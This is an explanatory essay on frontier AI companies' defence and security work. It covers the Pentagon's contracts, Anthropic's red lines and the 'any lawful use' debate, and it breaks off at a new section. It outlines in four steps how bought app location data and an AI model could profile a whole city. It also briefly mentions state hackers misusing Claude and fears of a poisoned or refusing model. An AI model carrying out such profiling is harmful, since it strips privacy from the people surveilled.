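# Should frontier AI companies work with governments on defence, cyber security and biodefense?

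## What AI companies supply to security agencies

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI are the best known. Their models write text and software, analyse documents and images, and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. National governments want these abilities for their security agencies, which fight wars, gather intelligence, defend computer networks and prepare for biological attacks and epidemics.

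Much of what the companies can offer is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used for both protection and attack. A model that finds a flaw in software helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the intruder who wants to exploit it. Similarly, what a vaccine designer needs to know about a virus is often what a weapon maker would need to know. Partly for this reason, people inside and outside the industry have argued since at least 2018 about whether AI companies should work with security agencies, and on what terms.

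Most of the public evidence is about the United States, mainly its Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has used the name Department of War since September 2025. The British government also works with some of the same companies, and the same question arises for any state that wants the best models for its own forces.

### Six forms of cooperation

In the simplest case, a company sells an agency a general model close to the one the public uses. In August 2026 the Department of War launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can use it for repetitive chores such as travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

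A company can also adapt a model for classified work. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security customers, and in July 2025 it promised the Pentagon prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on the department's own data. By then Palantir, a data analysis contractor, had built Claude into its work on classified networks. A company may also supply engineers to work alongside the military. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that a February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations.

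Some of the work is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or in a cipher that an attacker can use. OpenAI (2024) described working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to help defenders protect critical networks. They collaborated through DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The dual-use problem is especially clear here, because attackers could use a list of unrepaired flaws to break in.

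Companies also know things about attackers that governments may not, since some attackers are their customers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies (The Signal, *Google*, 2026). Six months later Google stopped a criminal group that was using AI to exploit a flaw previously unknown to the software's maker. Google shared only limited information about the attackers and the target (O'Brien, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*, 2026). Both disclosures were public, but under its Pentagon contract Google also agreed to brief officials directly on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", in both classified and open sessions.

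Some AI companies give government bodies access to their models for testing before release. Between May and August 2025 OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the British body that tests AI models for security risks, on ways to stop people using its models to make biological weapons. CyberScoop reported that the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and test models with no guardrails. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give their new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, before release. The details soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, and Reuters could not establish why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading companies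 accepted a wider voluntary framework for government review in August 2026, and that the administration does not plan to publish it.

The last form is withholding research at an agency's request. Public examples are scarce, perhaps because a successful request leaves little evidence. The nearest documented case concerns elliptic curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems and which a large enough quantum computer could break. Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to do one step of such an attack with a tenth of the resources. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, describes "pushback on the wisdom of publishing" and then a compromise. In March 2026 Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the method exists without revealing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum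 vulnerabilities responsibly* mentions that the company "engaged with the U.S. government" beforehand, but neither account says that an agency asked for secrecy. The method stayed secret for about two months, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from Google's earlier papers to produce circuits that need similar resources. Gidney now thinks open publication would have been better.

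Government requests about finished models are on the public record. The Information reported that in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the federal government had asked for this. OpenAI complied but objected in a blog post, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

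### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

Hardly any of this existed ten years ago. The first large attempt was Project Maven, the US military's first deep-learning system in operational use, which sorted images from drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. On 1 June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract, after roughly 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had signed a petition against building "warfare technology". Those figures come from *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The essay regrets Google's decision, arguing that the military will adopt AI as surely as it adopted electricity, and that without help from talented researchers it will find it harder to avoid crossing ethical lines.

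The first half of that argument has held up. Maven went on without Google, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, now runs on Palantir's software and includes frontier models. Maven's survival does not show whether Google's engineers would have made it more ethical.

After the petition, Google adopted principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. OpenAI's terms of service also banned "military and warfare" use. Google has since dropped its ban, and OpenAI removed its wording in early 2024. That October, OpenAI said it welcomed national security work such as logistics, translation, scientific research and the study of civilian harm, with an internal review of each proposal. It still forbade anyone to use its models to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. It already had a bioscience partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is best known for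 nuclear weapons research. OpenAI's policy now excluded particular uses rather than a kind of customer, and outsiders can police such a rule much less easily.

Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. That same month, Hays (2024) called military contracts the new "land grab" for AI companies. Google followed in 2025 by revising its AI principles. Google (2026) says it did so because it better understood AI's opportunities and risks. The Intercept says the change reversed a ban on surveillance and on technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

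On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which is the most the Pentagon could spend under it, not necessarily what the company has received. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the workflows would be used for, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

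### What the contracts asked for

More detail came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

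Much of the contracts' text concerns knowledge and advice, and all four include a clause on two-way information sharing. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies advise on those plans, report how their models perform and forecast where the technology is heading. Their engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

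The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf thinks the companies' forecasts have had little evidence behind them and favour risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. The Pentagon has some reason to rely on the companies, since nobody else sees an unreleased model so early. But this also makes the forecasts hard to check unless government testers get the same access.

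It is difficult to judge how close the contracts come to weapons. Their shared wording lists "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems" as areas in which the partners would refine the models. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, reads the papers as evidence that company engineers work in lockstep with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. The published wording is less specific than that. An autonomous system may be an armed drone or a supply truck, and the government blacked out the descriptions of the products it later added to the contracts.

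The February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government has not yet released the agreements covering those companies' work on classified networks, which may include one. Two documents contain a request that OpenAI's models refuse military users as rarely as possible. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision.

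### What the US military offers its staff now

Most military staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to use it daily. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes his message, in which he wrote, "It should be your teammate". At first the portal offered only Google's Gemini. Since 31 August 2026 staff can also choose ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model that the Pentagon lists as Starshield AI. Staff may use all three with sensitive but unclassified information. Claude was also due to be added, but the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits the company wanted in its contract.

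Officials' figures for use of GenAI.mil are hard to reconcile. On 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He added that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the second Trump administration. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure from a senior official that was higher than Mazol's total. It seems safe to conclude that more than half the workforce has tried the portal. It is less clear how much it helps them. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where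 the models had no access to the official's inbox.

Classified networks have a separate and longer list of suppliers. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, from May 2026, names eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They are to provide their technology "for lawful operational use". By September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and troops on Maven were using ChatGPT and Grok. Michael argued that, regardless of the merits of the dispute, relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leader in AI changes so often.

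### Four views

Opinions on this work fall into roughly four camps. The Pentagon and its supporters want companies to allow the government any lawful use of their models, without adding limits of their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have, in different ways, defended cooperation subject to red lines, which are uses that a company will not allow any customer. Some people would confine companies to protective work, such as repairing software or preparing for epidemics. Others think companies should refuse to work with security agencies at all.

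These camps disagree about principle, above all about whether elected governments or the makers of a technology should decide how soldiers and spies use it. They also disagree about facts. Red lines achieve little unless contracts or technical safeguards can hold a government to them, and unless a company can survive refusing a government's demands. Confining the work to protection requires a workable boundary between cyber defence and cyber attack, a rule for who is told first about a newly found security flaw, and some confidence that biodefense research will not help the people it is meant to stop. The case for supplying whatever the law allows is weaker if the models perform badly in military use. People in every camp also make assumptions about whether close ties between AI companies and the state make AI safer or concentrate power, and how those ties affect public trust in both.

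## The view that companies should supply whatever the law allows

The demand for any lawful use became US policy in January 2026, when Hegseth told officials in a Department of War (2026) AI strategy to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he ruled out models "that won't allow you to fight wars". But Michael, who led the talks with the AI companies, told reporters that the department still needs guardrails "tuned for military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026).

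Anthropic offered to adapt its usage policy for the Pentagon but would not drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human involvement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no company could object to individual military uses. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. In a post quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

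Most arguments for allowing any lawful use come from this dispute, and people on both sides tend to treat two different claims as one. One is that a government may turn down a supplier whose terms it dislikes. The other, much stronger claim is that a company has a duty to sell on the government's terms.

### Who should decide how a country uses force

The commonest argument appeals to democracy:

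1. People who answer to voters and courts should decide how a country uses force.
2. Company executives do not answer to voters.
3. A company that restricts military use more tightly than the law does is making some of those decisions itself.
4. So companies should accept the law as the only limit.

Michael put it as a matter of procedure: Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and everyone else complies. For one company to add its own rules on top is, he said, "not democratic". Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, calls the alternative a "corporatocracy", in which executives control foreign policy. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reports that Luckey would apply the same rule whoever was president. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, compares Anthropic to a firm that makes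 one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how pilots use the aircraft. Her essay is one of five in Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?*

Luckey's best point is that someone has to interpret even an innocuous limit. A term that forbids targeting innocent civilians raises the questions of who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the term is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in the answers.

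Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, grants that this is a legitimate worry and a fair reason to end a contract. But he thinks Luckey uses "believe in democracy" to mean two different things (Wiblin, 2026, *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*). Democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but that doesn't oblige private people to supply their labour and products for whatever purpose and on whatever terms the government chooses. A company that refuses a sale has not taken command of anything, and the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask the legislature for a law.

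This reply seems right about refusing a sale. It is less complete about a signed contract with limits in it, because the company then keeps some influence over a customer that has come to rely on it, but only because officials agreed to this. Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that Biden appointees who were "asleep at the wheel" were to blame for the original terms, but the Pentagon announced its own contract with Anthropic in July 2025, under Trump. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits as a check on a less scrupulous successor.

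Elected government also includes Congress. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, called both of Anthropic's limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Michael could fairly answer that one senator's approval is not a law. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, takes roughly that position. In an interview with the talk show TBPN, he agreed that surveillance law has not kept up with computers and said he would like Congress to fix it while Anthropic keeps selling to the government. He argued that if legality is not the standard, a private executive is deciding, and that people who prefer this because Congress is slow are giving up on the democratic process.

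Luckey goes further than Thompson and thinks the government may compel companies. Gizmodo reports that he cited President Truman's order to nationalise the railroads. But in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. If democratic authority can justify compulsion, that authority has to come from the legislature, not from a secretary's preferred contract wording.

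So the democratic argument gives a government good reason to reject a supplier's limits, but it does not show that the supplier must sell. It also gives companies little guidance outside democracies, because they cannot defer to voters and judges in a state without free elections or independent courts.

### Whether a military can depend on its supplier

Michael's other main argument is that soldiers need to know their tools will work in the middle of an operation. A supplier that judges uses case by case, or that can retrain its model, may take that certainty away, so he concludes that a military should not depend on one.

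Michael says that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions" in Anthropic's contract, including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. Three months of negotiation followed, much of it about hypothetical attacks. In one, hundreds of drones attack a base at night, and only an automated laser can stop them. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. Michael says Anthropic granted an exception for the drones but, for the missiles, suggested that he call whenever he needed one. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic called a similar account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to missile defence. Whichever account is right, Michael's argument is that nobody can list in advance every exception that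 a department of three million people will need.

Michael became more worried after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael took the question as a hint that the company might withdraw its software if it disapproved, while Anthropic says it discussed only routine technical matters. At the time, the military had no other AI model on its classified networks. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael describes asking himself what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next operation and left troops at risk. He also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it fail.

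In reply, Wiblin points out that the contract did not let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly, and that the Pentagon then accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI. Anthropic also promised, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, to help move the work to another provider without disrupting operations. Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after he declared it a risk, which a legal analysis in Just Security treats as a sign that he did not believe in the risk. But during a war with Iran, he may have planned to keep a supplier he distrusted only because he had nothing to replace it with, which was Michael's original complaint.

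A better objection is that a contract allowing any lawful use would not fix most of what Michael fears. A model can refuse an order or invent a fact because of how its maker trained it, whatever the contract permits. A rogue developer could work for any supplier, including one that had agreed to the Pentagon's wording. Technical testing and spare suppliers address these dangers more directly. Michael himself wants spare suppliers, and said "I need redundancy" when explaining why he wanted every leading company on the same terms. According to Vincent, the department planned to finish switching away from Claude by October, about seven months after the break. That would be far too slow in an emergency, but it shows that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere.

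The argument does oblige companies that choose to sell to state their limits clearly, give long notice before they leave and not alter a model without warning while people's lives depend on it. But it gives no reason for a company to enter the market, since one that never supplied the military cannot let it down mid-operation. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, said of the dispute, "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract". Curt Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who works on medical AI, agrees with Zegart that companies should not set military strategy, but he does not think the government should threaten a company's existence because its leaders have different values. Judge Rita Lin drew a similar line when she ruled against the designation in August 2026 (CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, citing CNN). A divided appeals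 panel has since sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

### Rivals that accept no such limits

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, is the clearest advocate of the argument from rivalry. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was ‘never a sense’ AI products* (Mathews, 2026), he says he would favour "very heavy" legal constraints on military AI if he knew that China, Russia and Iran would not build it. He is certain that they will build it and use it against the United States, so he thinks the Department of War should have "wide license".

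Others argue that the need is urgent. In his January strategy, Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. One speaker at a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) compared the contest to the nuclear race and put China 6 to 12 months behind. Zegart argues that a rigid rule about keeping humans in control could hinder even purely defensive actions, such as intercepting a nuclear missile.

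This argument gives a company a positive reason to help, unlike the arguments about democracy and dependability. Palantir has turned it into a general duty. According to Fortune (2026), the company published a 22-point manifesto in April 2026, drawn from a book Karp co-wrote, in which it argues that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" and must help the United States defend itself.

Michele Elam, a humanities professor who also contributed to the Stanford collection, distrusts the whole story of an AI race. She argues that industry marketing departments developed much of it and that companies profit from the rush. These are good reasons to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false, and Chinese military interest in AI is well documented.

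The argument applies directly to the limit on autonomous weapons, where a slower force might lose. Amodei answers that current models are too unreliable to control weapons and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. If he is right, removing the limit would bring no advantage yet. Thompson suspects that Amodei is right about the models but thinks the military should decide whether they are reliable enough.

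Rivalry with China has much less to do with surveillance at home, since the United States does not fall behind by declining to monitor Americans in bulk. Karp more or less concedes this. He says he is "totally in favor" of limits on how domestic agencies use AI, and wants Silicon Valley companies to form a consortium and impose the limits themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies may never add to the law. Karp replies that the Pentagon's focus is abroad and that it has no plans to use these products on Americans. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, likewise said that the Pentagon had "no interest" in either of the uses Anthropic ruled out, as Breaking Defense reported. If so, the limits would have barely constrained the Pentagon, and the real objection was to a company setting them.

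The duty is also weaker when other companies will supply the government. While Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks, an American who accepted Karp's premises could argue that Anthropic's refusal would leave the country weaker. By May 2026 eight companies had agreed to supply those networks, so one refusal mattered much less. The argument would be strong again if all the leading companies adopted the same limits. Even then, a duty to help defend a country would not determine the terms of that help. Anthropic says it has supported American forces on classified networks since June 2024, and a company might fulfil its duty through missile defence or intelligence analysis without agreeing to every lawful use.

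### A product as powerful as nuclear weapons

Thompson's own argument, from his essay *Anthropic and Alignment*, which Gruber (2026) quotes at length, is about power. He claims that international law ultimately depends on force, and that some capabilities limit even what the United States can do. It can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Amodei has repeatedly compared advanced AI to such weapons. To the extent that the comparison holds, Thompson argues, Anthropic is building a power base that could rival the US military, and no state would tolerate that. He concludes that unless the company accepts a subservient position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

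Thompson accepts that today's models are nowhere near this powerful. His argument is about the path Amodei himself predicts for them. Karp makes a cruder, more political version of the argument, warning that if AI companies take away white-collar jobs and also refuse to help the military, left and right will unite behind nationalising them (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*).

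Wiblin's first reply is that Thompson goes from describing what powerful states predictably do to saying what people should accept. A government may well crush a company that defies it, but that doesn't make it right. In the TBPN interview Thompson largely agreed. He said that he hadn't meant the essay as a judgement of good or bad, that he wished he had made this plain, and that the supply chain designation was "probably" too broad. By "intolerable" he meant intolerable to those who hold power.

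Read as a forecast, the argument gives companies a prudent reason to avoid a fight but no duty to supply. Wiblin's second reply is that the forecast did not fit the facts. A government that saw AI as a nuclear weapon in private hands would worry about every AI company. It would propose laws, guard the technology against theft and try to keep researchers on its side. The government instead punished one company over contract terms while signing deals with that company's rivals, whose models would be just as dangerous in private hands.

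This point was strong when Wiblin recorded it in March 2026, but it is somewhat weaker now. Since then the government has asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and the leading companies have accepted a voluntary framework for government review of new models. These look more like the actions of a state that wants control over the whole industry, as Thompson expected. But neither required a company to drop its limits on military use, and a state can control who receives a dangerous technology without gaining the right to use it however it likes.

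The nuclear comparison may even count against the "any lawful use" standard. If AI does become as powerful as nuclear weapons, there will be a strong case for taking decisions about it away from company executives, but also a reason for Congress to write tighter rules for the military, since existing law was written before anyone had AI that powerful. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who has argued for such oversight for years, answers that people can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

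## The view that companies should cooperate within limits they set

Anthropic shares much of Karp's worry about rival states. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He listed work that Claude already did for the military, including operational planning and cyber operations, and said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. But he does not accept that the law should be the only limit on what a government does with a model.

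Anthropic's two red lines are mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. It opposes such surveillance on principle, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls the practice a violation of fundamental rights.

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly that today's models are unreliable. Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital" and accepts that fully autonomous ones may one day be critical to national defence. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. He also wants oversight and guardrails that do not exist yet. If they did exist and the models improved, Anthropic could lift this restriction without contradicting itself, so it may not share the view of people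 who oppose such weapons on principle.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as those made by "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behaviour.

### Reasons for setting limits

Both companies start from the claim that democracies need strong AI to protect themselves. In 2024 OpenAI argued that AI could deter adversaries and even prevent wars, but also that people could use it to undermine democratic values. On this view, a company that arms a democracy to keep it free should not help its government watch the whole population, because that would undermine the freedom the company is trying to protect. This argument only justifies refusing uses that really threaten democracy, so it supports a short list of limits and does not give a company a general right to choose which military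 operations to support.

A company also knows things about its model that a customer does not, because it trained the model and has seen it fail. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, calls Anthropic's red lines "reasonable". O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, quotes him as saying that large language models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. Thompson's answer that the military should judge reliability for itself has some merit, since soldiers know the conditions they will fight in. That is a reason for joint testing, but it does not oblige a company to supply a product for a job it expects the product to do badly. The F-35 supplier in Zegart's comparison has no say over where pilots fly, but it can refuse to certify a part for stresses it was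 not built to bear.

OpenAI puts more weight on the influence a supplier gains by taking part. In 2024 it said it wanted to help set norms for military AI, and it has since agreed to join a Pentagon working group with other AI companies and cloud providers. It can point to one result. On 2 March 2026, three days after reaching its deal, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had accepted extra wording against surveillance of Americans, which also covers personal data bought from companies. However, Amodei had complained publicly about bought data four days earlier, so it is hard to tell how much of this change came from OpenAI's participation and how much from the public dispute.

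Others, like Wiblin, defend the limits simply as terms of sale. The blogger Scott Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that the Pentagon signed a contract containing Anthropic's usage policy and then tried to change it. He also argues that good citizenship does not oblige a company to help, because citizens owe obedience to the law, and the law includes freedom of contract and of conscience. This seems right, but it does not help a company choose its limits, because the same freedom would protect a company that set none.

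The remaining argument is that the law has fallen behind what models can do, so "any lawful use" permits things voters never agreed to. Amodei's example is that the US government can buy personal data.

### How lawful purchases can add up to mass surveillance

Suppose an agency wants to know which residents of a city of one million people support a protest movement. It could proceed like this:

1. Apps collect the data. A data broker pays the maker of a weather app to include a piece of the broker's code, which records where each phone goes. Advertising auctions are another source. When an app has space for an advert, an automated auction may send the phone's location and advertising ID (a code that identifies the device) to many possible buyers, and even the losing bidders can keep them.
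2. Brokers combine records from many apps and sell them. The agency buys location histories, and also records of what people browse and what they purchase.
3. A model links the records. The location data may carry no names, but a phone that spends every night at one house probably belongs to someone who lives there.
4. The model writes a profile of that person, covering work, friends, reading, medical appointments and attendance at rallies. It then does the same for everyone else in the city.

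The first two steps describe a real market. *Surveillance for Sale* (Resch) reports that Venntel, a broker that supplied federal agencies, advertised data from hundreds of millions of devices. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement both bought phone location data. The intelligence agencies also buy commercial data, and in September 2026 their coordinating office published its first report on the practice. Federal law enforcement has produced no equivalent, according to *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026). This evidence does not show that the Pentagon has used a model to profile a whole city, but *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models makes this possible.

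Each step may be lawful. The phone's owner accepted the app's terms, probably without reading them. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not generally stop private brokers from collecting or selling data. Once an agency lawfully holds records, studying them does not ordinarily count as a new search, although agencies have internal rules on handling Americans' data.

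The purchase is the disputed step. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a third party, such as a bank or a telephone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it made an exception, ruling that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history. Agencies have read this ruling as covering only data they compel a company to provide, leaving them free to buy the same kind of data as any other customer can. Resch points out that an agency then needs money in its budget rather than probable cause.

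AI changes the result because cost used to limit this kind of work. To use illustrative figures, if an analyst needed eight hours to build one profile, profiling a city of one million would take 4,000 analysts a full year. An agency therefore had to choose whom to investigate, and usually needed some reason for the choice. If a model could build each profile for a dollar, the agency could profile the whole city for a million dollars and would not have to choose. The number of mistakes would also grow, since a model that was wrong about 1% of people would mislabel 10,000 of them.

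Judges have noticed that privacy depended partly on the difficulty of surveillance. In a 2012 case about a tracking device on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that people had expected the police not to record a driver's every movement for weeks, because in most cases they "simply could not". Language models remove much of the practical barrier to reading and cross-checking records.

### What courts and Congress have done about bought data

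The law changed in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about a bank robbery that police had solved with Google's location records. The Court held that acquiring such records is a search, even if they cover only a short period and the user let Google store them. It reasoned that users do not give up privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

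That weakens the case for buying location data without a warrant but does not settle it, because the police in *Chatrie* compelled Google to hand over the records rather than buying them. Resch found no court that had directly decided whether a purchase counts as a search. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court's reasoning should cover purchases but doubt that judges will say so soon. Agencies buy data in secret, which makes purchases hard to challenge, and litigation can take years, as it did in *Chatrie*, which began with a warrant from 2019.

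The ruling may also give less protection to the other records in the example. Laperruque and Ringrose read it as making protection depend on how sensitive the data is and whether the person meant the company to see and use it. Shoppers do mean the shop to see what they buy, so purchase records could easily fall outside the new protection.

Congress could act faster. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close the gap, and POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* lists two other bills that address it, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, led by Senator Ron Wyden, and the SAFE Act, led by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Mike Lee. None has become law. Civil liberties groups hoped to make such a change a condition of renewing Section 702, the law that lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 without a deal,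 though collection can continue until about March 2027 under approvals a special court had already given.

The government wants Congress to restore FISA Section 702, possibly through the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November it was undecided whether the bill would include it (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). Guariglia (2026) argues against that route in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*. Agencies can still buy Americans' data without a warrant. Amodei's February description of the law remains largely accurate, although *Chatrie* has made buying location data riskier for the government.

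The example is good evidence that "any lawful use" permits more than it seems to. It is weaker evidence that a company can prevent the surveillance by refusing, because refusal withholds only that company's model. There are eight suppliers on the classified networks, so one company's limit may delay the surveillance or draw attention to the gap in the law, but only a law or a court ruling can close that gap.

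### Where Anthropic and OpenAI differ

The two companies have nearly the same red lines but uphold them in different ways. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out both uses, whatever the law said, and was prepared to lose the contract over it. Amodei's argument depends on the law being inadequate.

OpenAI accepted the use of its models for "all lawful purposes". It expressed far more confidence in existing law, which it said already "heavily" restricts domestic surveillance by the Pentagon. Its contract refers to current laws and policies, and OpenAI believes those standards would still bind the Pentagon if the government later relaxed them. OpenAI also relies on control over how the model runs. The military reaches the model only through the cloud, OpenAI keeps its own safety systems in place, and company staff with security clearances monitor the work. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous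 weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal does not provide.

OpenAI thinks its approach is safer and has criticised other companies for weakening their technical guardrails and relying on usage policies. That is a fair criticism of any promise a company cannot check. But OpenAI's addition on 2 March, which spelled out a ban on using bought data, suggests that existing law was not enough for its surveillance limit. If the law had clearly forbidden this use, there would have been little need for the addition.

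Officials also dispute Amodei's reading of the law. Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal", but he and Amodei may mean different things by the term. If it means intercepting everyone's calls, Parnell's claim is well supported, but if it includes combining data that brokers sell openly, the law is much less clear. Alexander also worries that the work would probably be classified, so a company that suspected illegal use might be unable to mention it, let alone take it to court.

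### The objection that private limits are unaccountable

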